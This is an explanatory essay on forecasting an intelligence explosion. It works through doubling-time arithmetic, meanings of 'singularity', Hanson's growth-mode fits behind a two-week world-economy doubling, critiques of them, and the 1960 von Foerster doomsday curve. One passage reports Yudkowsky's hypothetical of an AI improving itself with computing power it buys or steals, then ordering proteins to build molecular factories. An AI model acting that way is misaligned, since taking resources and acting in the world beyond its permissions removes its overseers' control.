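# Predicting an intelligence explosion: the two-week doubling of the world economy and the idea of a singularity

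## Growth rates, doubling times and the meanings of "singularity"

A technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history caused by technology, in most versions by machines more intelligent than people. One route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones in turn, until machine intelligence far exceeds the human level. Since the 1960s, statisticians, science-fiction writers, inventors, philosophers and economists have tried to predict such an event. Some fit curves to the long record of world population or output and extrapolate them, while others consider what would happen once machines could do the work of their own designers.

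The economist Robin Hanson relies mostly on fitting curves to past growth. He extrapolated the pattern of past economic eras to a new one in which the world economy doubles about every two weeks. Judging that figure or competing estimates requires a few terms and some arithmetic.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) gives "bananas, submarines, magazine articles" as examples. Without the adjustment, higher prices alone would look like growth. If output rises by 3% while prices rise by 5%, the total in current money goes up by about 8%, but the world has only 3% more goods and services.

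The growth rate is the percentage by which GWP rises in a year, and the doubling time is how long GWP takes to double at that rate. One follows from the other. An economy that grows continuously at rate r is e^(rt) times its starting size after t years. Setting e^(rt) equal to 2 gives

doubling time = ln 2 / r, where ln 2 is about 0.693.

At 3% a year, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.03, or about 23 years. Strictly, r is a continuously compounded rate. For an economy that is a fraction g larger after each full year, the exact formula is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), which at 3% gives 23.4 years instead of 23.1. The difference matters little at ordinary rates but a lot at extreme ones. An economy that grows by 100% in a year doubles in one year by definition, while 0.693 / 1 gives a little over eight months.

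If the world economy doubled every two weeks, it would double 26 times in a year and end the year about 67 million times as large as it began (2^26 = 67,108,864). At 3% growth a year, 26 doublings would take roughly six centuries.

| Doubling time | Growth over one year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 15 years | 4.7% |
| 2.6 years | 30% |
| 1 year | 100% |
| 1 month | about 4,100-fold |
| 2 weeks | about 67-million-fold |

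The table includes a 30% row because economists who write about AI often use that rate as the threshold for "explosive growth". It is ten times the world economy's current growth rate but far below Hanson's figure.

The world economy now grows at a little over 3% a year. The usual source is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which, as Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing* explains, harmonises national figures and adds its own near-term projections. In October 2026 the IMF put world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). These are real rates, adjusted for inflation. At the 2025 rate the economy doubles in about 20 years, and at the 2026 rate in nearly 23. Both are slower than the 15 years that Hanson used for the industrial era.

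The forecasts vary, but by too little to matter here. The figure for 2026 was 3.0% in July, and the IMF also publishes a version that weights countries at market exchange rates. An IMF official quoted in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) said growth in 2026 would have fallen to 2.5% if countries and companies had not cushioned the oil shock from the war in the Middle East. Even that would only have lengthened the doubling time to 28 years. The same report attributes much of the slight upgrade since July to investment in AI infrastructure. Such spending counts towards output in the year it happens, so it is little guide to what the machines will later produce.

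### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth at a constant rate is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time, such as 20 years. The absolute gains become enormous, but the economy's size remains finite at any date.

Suppose instead that the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, so that an economy twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. The first doubling takes 20 years, the next 10, the next 5, then 2.5, and so on. There are infinitely many doublings in this series, yet their lengths add up to only 40 years. This is hyperbolic growth, and the date at which the curve becomes infinite is called a finite-time singularity. Starting both economies at 100:

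| Years elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 200 | 200 |
| 30 | 283 | 400 |
| 35 | 336 | 800 |
| 39 | 386 | 4,000 |
| 40 | 400 | infinite |

For the first 20 years an observer with imperfect data could hardly tell the two apart.

Size can reach infinity in a finite time even if the growth rate does not double with each doubling of size. If the growth rate is proportional to size raised to some power b, each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before. When b is above zero and the first doubling takes D years, size reaches infinity after D / (1 − 2^(−b)) years. With D at 20, this takes the 40 years above if b is 1, 68 years if b is one half, and about 300 years if b is one tenth. If b is zero or negative, size never reaches infinity. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reviews more elaborate models and similarly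 finds that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

Accelerating growth does not always lead to a finite-time singularity. If successive doublings take 20 years divided by one, two, three and so on (20, 10, 6.7, 5 and 4 years), the doubling times approach zero but their sum grows without limit, so the economy speeds up forever and is still finite at every date. Since no real economy can be infinite, a finite-time singularity is best read as a date before which the equation must fail. The mathematics does not identify what would make growth depart from the equation.

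### Four things people mean by the word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite, as it does on a hyperbola. Writers on technology have used the word to mean at least three other things.

One meaning of "singularity" is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge held that people cannot foresee what happens after minds greater than theirs arrive. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the term's original meaning. It concerns what forecasters can know and implies no particular growth curve, since an economy growing at 3% could be unintelligible to us and one growing at 3,000% could be fairly easy to describe.

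Hanson uses "singularity" to mean an abrupt jump in the growth rate, "an overwhelming departure from prior trends". He divides the past into what he calls growth modes, eras in which the economy grew at one characteristic exponential rate, and a singularity is the switch from one mode to a much faster one. The Industrial Revolution was a singularity in this sense, so historians can study singularities that have already happened.

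The statistician I. J. Good published the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Some authors reserve the term for growth to infinity in finite time, while others mean any rapid rise in machine intelligence that machines themselves drive. According to a forum answer titled *What are the differences between a singularity*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but still predicts a slow takeoff, meaning a gradual passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it.

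Listing only four meanings is a simplification. *Models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) also lists accelerating change (the inventor Ray Kurzweil's sense) and simply the emergence of superintelligence, and Singularity Weblog offers seventeen definitions. The word has so many associations that Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon in defence of the intelligence explosion, began by listing things the argument did not assume, including that technological trends are exponential or that Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) will continue.

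A two-week doubling fits only one of the four meanings. An economy that keeps doubling every two weeks is growing exponentially, so it never reaches infinity in finite time. Its curve is much steeper than today's but has the same shape. The hyperbolic example above also passes through a two-week doubling, its tenth, but the eleventh takes one week, the twelfth half a week, and infinity comes two weeks after the tenth ends. A single doubling fits either curve, so telling them apart requires comparing successive doublings. This is harder during a switch between growth modes, when doublings also shorten for a while before they settle at the new length.

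Hanson's new era would be a singularity only in the sense of a jump in growth. The growth rate would rise nearly 600-fold, from the IMF's 2026 rate to a doubling every two weeks. The new era doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and it isn't a prediction horizon either, since Hanson uses ordinary economic theory to forecast its wages, interest rates, rents and urban density.

### A faster economy and an intelligence explosion are different claims

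Yudkowsky (2013) warned in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the intelligence explosion is "not the same thesis" as a general speed-up of the economy or of technology, and he used Hanson's work to make the point. Hanson's preferred route to human-level machines is whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. The emulation can do what the original person could do, perhaps faster. The first might cost billions of dollars and the millionth only thousands, so factories can mass-produce skilled labour, which has been scarce throughout history. Growth speeds up enormously because new workers no longer take twenty years to raise and train. This growth does not require any mind to be cleverer than the cleverest human or to design a better mind. Hanson says in IEEE Spectrum that his forecast does not depend on how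 fast the intelligence of machines increases.

An intelligence explosion could also happen in an economy that grows much as before. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes explosions by what the machines have to improve. In a software intelligence explosion, better software alone is enough, so the process could run on existing chips. Other versions also need better chip designs, or more chip factories. The software version could progress a long way before it had much effect on GWP. Hanson's reasoning about diminishing returns supports the same conclusion. He argues that a very large gain in one part of a system usually does little for the whole, so he thinks no improvement confined to one small sector could start a new era. A machine that was extremely good at designing machines, but did nothing else, would be such an improvement.

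In the scenario Yudkowsky sketches, a software explosion soon changes the physical economy too. The AI first improves itself with whatever computing power it can buy or steal, then solves protein folding, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email and uses them to build molecular factories. Someone who doubts the last step can accept a software explosion and still expect years of ordinary economic growth, held back by construction, farming and other work that better software does not directly speed up.

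Rapid economic growth without an intelligence explosion is easier to envisage than the reverse. Emulations of ordinary people would speed up the economy without superintelligence, for as long as nobody built anything smarter. An intelligence explosion without faster economic growth would require a delay before it affected the economy, and would last only as long as that delay.

Delays can matter as much as the strength of a feedback, which Yudkowsky illustrates with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. In a chain reaction, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, and the multiplication factor k is the average number each one leads to. In the Chicago reactor k reached 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It went that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same k on their own,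 the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The economic loop runs through factories that take years to build, while a software loop runs through the training of new models, which is much quicker. Forethought likewise gives software the shortest time lags and chip production the longest.

Yudkowsky uses k as a loose metaphor for the returns an AI gets from using its intelligence to improve itself. If k is below one, each improvement leads to less than one further improvement, and self-improvement fizzles out. If k is slightly above one, AI takes over more and more of the world's mental work, and economic growth rises gradually until the economy doubles in a month to a year. He calls this combustion and roughly attributes the view to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed it. If k is well above one and each round of self-improvement is short, the result is an intelligence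 explosion.

The last two differ on whether an AI's work on itself resembles anything in the economic record. The argument for combustion is that the world is already full of intelligent agents who invent things and reinvest the proceeds, and the result has been roughly exponential growth. On this view, a single AI would be a small addition to an economy of seven billion people, and most progress in AI would still come from that wider economy. Yudkowsky answers that people have never been able to use the proceeds of agriculture, science or computing to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms for thinking, but that an AI could make such changes to itself. If he is right, past human growth rates are a poor guide to what an AI would do.

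## Hanson's growth modes: where the two-week figure comes from

The forecast of a two-week doubling comes only from past growth rates. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted exponential curves to two million years of estimated world output. In his preferred fit, each era grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before it, so he asked how fast a further era would grow if it kept to the pattern. He revised the paper several times up to December 2000, and the numbers below come from the May 2000 version. In an email in April 2000, Hanson described the paper as predicting an economic "singularity" and called the result "a fantastic and radical prediction".

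### Two million years in 54 numbers

Most earlier work on the very long run had used population. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, Hanson was the first to study economic output over that timescale. Population was a fair stand-in for output as long as people lived near subsistence, because productivity gains mostly went to supporting more people. In the last century or so, wealth has risen much faster than population, so population no longer tracks output.

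Nobody measured world output before modern times, so Hanson used a reconstruction by the Berkeley economic historian J. Bradford De Long. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (De Long 1998) multiplies estimates of population by estimates of income per head. For 1820 onwards, De Long took incomes from the economic historian Angus Maddison. For earlier dates, he relied on a pattern in the figures from 1820 to the Second World War, in which average income was about $1,165 higher, in 1990 prices, when population growth was one percentage point a year higher. He assumed that this relation had always held and used it to estimate earlier incomes from population growth. When the think tank Equitable Growth reprinted the paper in 2014, De Long admitted that "we can make data up out of thin air" in this way. As a check, he cited skeletal evidence that men before industrialization averaged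 about 63 inches in height. Men today average 69 inches, so he concluded that the earlier men must have been poor and underfed.

This method gives incomes of about $90 to $165 per person at every date up to 1700, so output in the early part of the series mostly tracks population. From 5000 BC to AD 1500, output grows 115-fold and population 85-fold.

De Long made one more adjustment that affects the forecast. About three-quarters of today's spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. He estimated, "somewhat arbitrarily", that these new goods had made people four times better off, on top of the growth Maddison measured. With this factor, world output grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000 and doubled every 15 years after 1950. Without it, output grew 19-fold over the century and doubled about every 18 years after 1950. De Long published both series. Hanson used the one with the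 factor, while AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses the one without.

Hanson changed only De Long's figures for dates before 10,000 BC, which went back to one author's speculations from 1960. He replaced them with two newer estimates of about 10,000 people around two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. By 10,000 BC there were about 4 million. The growth rate for the whole hunting era therefore depends on about three numbers. Going from 10,000 to 4 million people takes 8.6 doublings, which over two million years is one doubling every 230,000 years.

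### Four exponentials, or three that blend

The simplest way to string eras together is to add them up. Suppose each mode is an exponential of its own that has been there all along, though tiny at first. Total output is then

output = A₁ · 2^(t/D₁) + A₂ · 2^(t/D₂) + ...

where each D is a mode's doubling time and each A sets its size. A slow term can lead for ages until a faster one, which started out minute, overtakes it.

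Hanson needed four terms for a good fit, with doubling times of 230,000 years, 860 years, 58 years and 15 years. Three of these correspond to hunting, farming and industry. The 58-year term, which dominated from 1730 to 1903, has no obvious counterpart in history. It seemed to be needed only because simply adding the other three terms makes the switch from farming to industry too abrupt.

His remedy was a formula economists use for combining inputs, known as constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, the total is

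C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

When *a* equals 1, this is the plain sum again. As *a* rises, the total follows the larger mode more closely and the switch between modes becomes sharper. As *a* falls towards zero, the two modes blend over a longer period. Hanson reads a value above 1 as a sign that the modes replace each other, as farmers and hunters do when they compete for land. He takes a value below 1 to mean that they help each other, as when better farming frees workers for industry.

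The effect is easier to see in the growth rate of C, which is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates. The new mode's weight is

y^a / (x^a + y^a).

When the modes are equally large, each has a weight of 50%. For the arrival of farming, Hanson's fitted value of a is 2.4, so the new mode must be 2.5 times as large as the old one to reach a weight of 90%. For the arrival of industry, the fitted value is 0.094, and the new mode must be about 14 billion times as large. With a this low, x and y are plainly not sectors that a statistician could measure.

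With CES, three modes were enough:

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before | Takes the lead | Doublings of output it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth | 34 million years | – | 550 million BC | 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152-fold | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The top row is based on brain size, not the output series. Since animals became common in the fossil record, the mass of the largest animal has doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size (body volume raised to the power 2/3) has doubled about every 50 million. Together, these rates imply that the largest brains doubled about every 34 million years (1/50 + (2/3)/70 ≈ 1/34). Hanson added this as the mode before hunting, but conceded that growth in brain size is not obviously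 growth in output.

The industry row also looks odd, because industry takes the lead in 2020 but has already added nine doublings by 2000. Hanson measures a mode's contribution by comparing actual output with what the older modes alone would have produced, and a mode that blends in this slowly adds a great deal before it leads.

Both versions have eight adjustable numbers and fit almost equally well. Hanson puts the average error at 1.8% for the four exponentials and 1.7% for the CES version, compared with 10% for a single hyperbola. He preferred the CES version, and the two-week figure depends on that preference.

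### From 6.3 years to two weeks

Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would resemble one of the past ones. Since 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, the rest is division:

- 329 / 246 = 1.3 weeks, if the next jump is like the one from hunting to farming
- 329 / 152 = 2.2 weeks, if it is like the one from brains to hunting (Hanson has 2.1, presumably from unrounded figures)
- 329 / 144 = 2.3 weeks, if it is like the one from farming to industry

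Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The estimate is precise because the three speed-ups are so close together, but in an earlier draft they were not. The programmer Hal Finney replied to that draft in March 2000, in a mailing-list message titled *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*. He copied in a table with doubling times of 1,367,000 years, 130,000 years, 908 years and 6.3 years, which give speed-ups of about 11, 143 and 144. Applied to 6.3 years, these give two forecasts of 2.3 weeks and one of seven months. By May, Hanson had switched to the newer population estimates and added brain growth as the earliest mode. He had good reason to drop forty-year-old guesswork, but the revision also removed the one speed-up that differed greatly from the others.

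### How far the figure moves

Hanson measures the latest jump in growth by dividing the farming doubling time, 909 years, by the industrial doubling time of D years. If the next jump is the same size, the new doubling time will be D divided by that ratio, or D²/909 years. An estimate of D that is twice as long therefore makes the forecast doubling time four times as long.

So a good deal turns on whether D is really 6.3. The world economy has never doubled that fast. Hanson's explanation is that it is still midway through a slow transition and that the 15 years he observes is a blend of old and new. Someone who would sooner start from growth that has actually happened can redo the sum with the same doubling times for brains, hunting and farming:

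| Starting doubling time | Speed-ups | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years (CES fit) | 144 to 246 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| 15 years (observed, 1950–2000) | 61 to 246 | 3 to 13 weeks |
| 18 years (the same, without the new-goods factor) | 51 to 246 | 4 to 18 weeks |
| 23 years (growth of 3% a year) | 40 to 246 | 5 weeks to 7 months |

The four-exponential fit gives a much wider range of future doubling times. It also starts from 15 years, but it contains two small jumps, from 860 years to 58 and from 58 to 15. Hanson gets possible doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years from it. The two formulas fit the past about equally well, but their predicted doubling times differ by a factor of up to about 150.

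Errors in the ancient data affect the forecasts less than one might expect, because a mistake about farming's growth rate makes one jump smaller and the other larger. A mistake about industry's growth rate would not be offset in this way. One of De Long's sources puts the population of 5000 BC at eight times the usual estimate. If that were right, the farming economy would have doubled roughly every 1,700 years instead of every 909. The jump from hunting to farming would shrink to about 130-fold, and the jump from farming to industry would grow to about 270-fold. The forecasts would be 2.5 and 1.2 weeks, so the range would hardly change.

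Hanson's own estimate of the doubling time has changed over the years. In the first announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he put it "between one month and four years", which is close to what the four exponentials yield. In the December 2000 abstract, he wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a doubling time "measured in days, not years". Econlib's *Nonlinear Think* (2004) quotes a later passage in which he gives seven to sixteen days.

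By 2008 Hanson was using the observed rate. In IEEE Spectrum he starts from a 15-year doubling, applies a speed-up of between 60- and 250-fold, and arrives at a doubling time of "a week to a month". But 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months. The same speed-ups give roughly a week to a month (1.3 to 5.5 weeks) if they are applied to 6.3 years, so the article seems to combine the new speed-ups with the old starting point. In *Flexible Law Wins*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson again starts from 15 years and reaches "every few weeks or less", this time citing past speed-ups of more than 150-fold. But if the industrial economy doubles every 15 years, it grows only about 60 times as fast as the farming economy did. Another Overcoming Bias post gives "about a month", which is within the three to thirteen weeks that the observed rate supports.

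Someone who accepts the pattern but starts from observed growth should therefore expect a doubling time of weeks to months. Even with a doubling time of seven months, the economy would more than triple in a year.

### When it would happen

For the date, Hanson assumed that eras resemble one another in how much they grow before the next one arrives. Different ways of counting give very different answers:

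| Fit and method of counting | If industry lasts as long as other human modes | If it lasts as long as brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Four exponentials | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 2162 |
| CES, doublings of output that industry has added | 1976 or 1996 | 2072 |
| CES, doublings of the industrial mode since it took the lead | 2067 or 2075 | 2120 |

The bottom row follows from the 7.6 doublings that farming added. If industry takes the lead in 2020 and also adds 7.6 doublings, at 6.3 years each, the next mode comes 48 years later, in about 2068.

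Three of the dates had passed before Hanson finished the paper. In his 2008 article, he takes this as a sign that the world is "already overdue", because hunting doubled the economy nine times, farming seven times, and industry ten times so far. If industry lasts for sixteen doublings, as brain growth did, he expects the transition by around 2075, but six more doublings at 15 years each would take until nearly 2100.

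Readers of Hanson's blog have complained that the forecast is so loose that it is hard to hold him accountable for it. When he restated the model in a post, one commenter pointed out that if growth shot up in 2130, Hanson would be right, but most people who had heard the forecast would be dead. The complaint is fair about the timing. The predicted growth rate is more definite, though nobody can check it until a transition begins.

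Hanson ran one test, refitting both models to the data up to 1900 and using them to forecast the twentieth century. The four exponentials gave 35-fold growth, close to the 37-fold growth in De Long's series. The CES version gave only 22-fold growth, mainly because it placed industry's takeover in 2060 instead of 2020. It still gave nearly the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that estimates of growth rates are more reliable than estimates of timing.

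This is a better test than most forecasts of this sort get, but it has limits. Hanson used a single cut-off date and chose his formulas already knowing how the century had gone. The 37-fold growth he was trying to predict also includes De Long's factor for new goods. The version that did well allows a next doubling time of up to four years, while the version that produced the two-week figure missed by 40%.

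### What the jump would look like

To picture the transition, Hanson gave the next mode a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and let it blend in as gradually as industry had. He supposed that it first became noticeable in 2041, when it would raise the growth rate by 6%, for example from 4% a year to 4.24%. A year earlier, the increase would have been below 0.4%. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had from two million BC to 2040. His article in IEEE Spectrum describes a similar course. Within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth, output is doubling annually, and two years later it might grow a million-fold.

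The phrase "as gradually as industry" can mislead, because the formula measures gradualness in doublings of the new mode, not years. With Hanson's fitted values, the industrial mode takes about 430 years to go from 10% to 90% of the weight in the growth rate. A mode with the same value of *a* and a doubling time of 2.3 weeks takes about three years.

The historical series offers some evidence about how much warning people would get. Paul Christiano has proposed calling an AI takeoff slow if the world economy completes a doubling in four years before it first completes one in a single year. For AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo looked for past violations of the general rule, meaning times when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling within four times as many. He found two apparent cases, both during the spread of farming. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC although it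 had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently with no earlier doubling in 24,000 years, though the records for that period are sparse. In the Industrial Revolution, slower doublings came before the fast ones, as the rule requires.

Kokotajlo's table comes mostly from De Long, so it is not independent evidence. The table does show that Hanson's two human transitions were of different kinds, which agrees with the very different values of a that he fitted to them. By this test, the next transition he describes looks more like the arrival of farming, even though he modelled it on the arrival of industry. If output goes from ordinary growth to annual doublings in three years, there is little time for a complete four-year doubling first.

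### Is there a pattern at all?

The history of human output contains two transitions. Adding brain growth gives a third, but brain growth is not growth in output. Holden Karnofsky is sympathetic to forecasts of explosive growth, but in *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, he sees no very strong reason why growth modes should follow any pattern in their timing or speed. If they do follow one, he thinks Hanson's extrapolation is a reasonable best guess about what comes next.

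Hanson offers a tentative mechanism, in which a new mode can't start until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Farming may have needed a certain density of hunters, and industry a certain number of farmers. On this view, the next mode is already growing at roughly its eventual speed while it is still too small to notice in the economic totals. He points to science as a precedent. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Nobody has found anything comparable that doubles every two weeks today, but that is weak evidence against him. Something a billionth the size of the economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would be as large as the economy within sixteen months, so it could easily be absent now and still arrive on his schedule. This mechanism would explain why growth rates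 jump, but not why the next jump should be 150-fold rather than, say, 10-fold.

The missing 6.3-year doubling is a more serious problem. Finney doubted the number from the start, saying that the American stock market had taken more like 15 to 20 years to double for most of the century. Hanson could answer that the CES version didn't predict such fast growth by 2000, but it did predict acceleration. With his fitted values, the weighted average implies growth of nearly 6% in 2026, or a doubling every 12 years, while the IMF expects 3.1%. De Long's allowance for new goods would add about 0.7 percentage points a year, which still leaves a wide gap. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. Even on Hanson's own fit, industry wouldn't reach a 90% weight until the 2230s, so a new mode arriving this century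 would interrupt the shift to industry long before the economy reached the growth rate from which the two-week calculation starts.

In *Phase transitions and AGI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that the slow approach to a 6.3-year doubling time might simply reflect industry's spread from country to country. Britain and the Netherlands switched to industrial growth first, then the rest of Europe, then Japan and others, and a single curve for the world economy merges these separate transitions into one long one. A critic replied that a 6.3-year doubling time means growth of about 12% a year, and that Britain, where the revolution supposedly began, had never grown nearly that fast. The British economy grew by about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and by about 2% a year from then until the early 1900s. Since Britain never reached the 12% rate, that rate can't have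 spread from there to other countries. The defender of growth modes granted that the British figures suggested a smoother process and that the picture was less clear than he had thought.

The same critic objected that a model with eight adjustable numbers can fit almost any bumpy series. He proposed generating artificial histories from a random process with smoothly accelerating growth, then fitting a few exponentials to them. He guessed that the results would look about as step-like as the real record does. That would be a good test, but nobody had run it by the end of the discussion. A comment under the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* points out that if a modeller says only that history equals some curve plus an error, every curve fits, because the error term can account for any gap between the curve and the data. Comparing growth modes with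 smooth acceleration therefore requires specifying how large the errors should be and how they behave from one century to the next, and Hanson's paper specifies neither.

Hanson replies to most of this that thin evidence is still evidence. On Overcoming Bias he grants that data on the largest patterns in history are very limited and calls his numbers "only very rough guesses", but he thinks it would be crazy not to notice such patterns. He also points out that a forecast of today's growth would have sounded just as absurd to a farmer, or a forecast of farming's growth to a hunter. That is a good answer to anyone who rejects the figure merely because it sounds fantastic, but it isn't evidence that a third jump is coming. Hanson seems to recognize this. The 2008 article opens with the statement that he expects a discontinuity more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but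 on his blog he called this a bit too bold and said that the last draft he had sent the magazine claimed only that one "may" follow, "just as dramatic" as those two.

### The figure in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) brought the two-week doubling to far more readers, though the book makes little use of it. Bostrom opens the first chapter with growth modes. To convey the past speed-ups, he asks how long the economy took to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. It took about a million years in early prehistory, two centuries by 5000 BC, and takes ninety minutes today. He then gives Hanson's doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years, and explains that the present economy is a mixture of farming and industry and does not yet double every 6.3 years. He says that another transition of similar size would have the world economy doubling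 "about every two weeks".

Bostrom reports the number correctly but leaves out both the four-exponential fit, with its doubling times of up to four years, and the longer times that follow from observed growth. He needed these alternatives less than Hanson did, because his argument does not depend on the figure. The chapter's introduction says that he does not "place much weight on this observation", and he holds that the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises". He suggests that someone persuaded by the growth curves may find it hard to imagine an economy that doubles in weeks without minds much faster and more efficient than biological ones. He also drops the word "singularity", which he thinks has acquired too many meanings and too many utopian associations.

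## The hyperbolic curve: from a doomsday in November 2026 to an explosion in 2047

Hanson's growth modes are long stretches of steady growth with jumps between them. On a rival view of the same history, the growth of the human population and economy has sped up continuously, because a larger world grows faster than a smaller one. The agricultural and industrial revolutions are then small deviations from a single curve. On this view the curve is a hyperbola, so it reaches infinity at a definite date. The best-known early calculation put that date at Friday, 13 November 2026.

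### The population formula of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a short paper in the journal *Science*, extrapolated the growth of world population. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian physicist who helped to found cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, reports that the three used 24 published estimates of world population, running from the start of the Christian era to 1958. Their best fit was

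population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

The bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero in mid-November 2026, and the population then becomes infinite.

The formula is based on the idea that interactions between people affect population growth, an effect that exponential growth leaves out. Under exponential growth, two villages that each grow by 1% a year also grow by 1% together, whether or not their people interact. But people compete for land, which slows growth, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. If copying has the larger effect, a larger population grows at a faster rate.

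Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, collected the actual population figures up to 2010 that appear here beside the formula's:

| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 7 October 2026 | 1,700 | 8.3 |

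Five weeks before the predicted doomsday in November 2026, the formula gives a population of 1.7 trillion. The real population is about 8.3 billion and grows by less than 1% a year.

World population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, as Willms notes. The formula implies annual growth of 0.99 divided by the number of years left until November 2026, which comes to 1.9% in 1975 and 3.7% in 2000. Actual growth was just over 2% a year for most of the 1960s, fell below the curve's rate in the mid-1970s and kept falling. Population stayed above the curve for another twenty years because of the lead it had built up in the 1950s and 1960s.

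The cause was a drop in births, not famine or crowding. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Roodman adopts the explanation that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. If that is right, technological progress made population growth accelerate and later ended that acceleration.

### How to find the date of infinity

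The general form of the curve is

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B),

where y is the size of the population or economy, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s · y^B. As in the earlier examples, growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is above zero.

The date is easiest to find by following x = y^(−B), which shrinks towards zero as y grows. By the chain rule,

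dx/dt = −B · y^(−B−1) · dy/dt = −B · y^(−B−1) · s · y^(1+B) = −sB.

The powers of y cancel, so x falls at a constant speed, like a candle burning down. It starts at y₀^(−B), where y₀ is today's size, and reaches zero after y₀^(−B) / (sB) years. At that moment y is infinite. Since s · y₀^B is today's growth rate, this simplifies to

time left = 1 / (B × current growth rate).

Von Foerster's exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a B of 1.01. His curve implies growth of 1.48% a year in 1960, so the time left until doomsday is 1 / (1.01 × 0.0148), or 67 years, which again gives the end of 2026.

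The formula also shows why these forecasts are fragile. They depend on B, which comes from thousands of years of data, and on the current growth rate, which can change in a generation. If the growth rate halves, the predicted time left doubles.

### More people, more ideas

A curve that fits the data is more persuasive if there is an explanation for it. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer derived the hyperbola from two old ideas. The first, from Malthus, is that before modern times population grew until incomes fell back to subsistence. The second is that inventing something costs the same however many people use it. A world with twice as many people should have twice as many inventors, and everyone benefits from what each of them invents.

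Suppose output is A · P^α, where A is technology, P is population, and α is below one because land is fixed and extra hands add less and less. If output per person always returns to a subsistence level c, then A · P^α = c · P, and so A = c · P^(1−α). Technology must therefore grow (1 − α) times as fast as population. Now suppose each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, so that technology grows at a rate π · P. Putting the two together,

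population growth rate = π · P / (1 − α).

The growth rate is proportional to the population, so the population follows a hyperbola with B equal to 1. Kremer assembled population estimates going back a million years and regressed the growth rate on population size. According to Roodman, Kremer obtained B values of 1.03 and 1.22 in two versions of the regression.

Kremer's other evidence came from geography. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By about 1500, before lasting contact, the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, then Australia. Tasmania had simpler tools than the Australian mainland, and the people of Flinders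 Island had died out. This order matches the theory's prediction, but the evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only five cases and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals.

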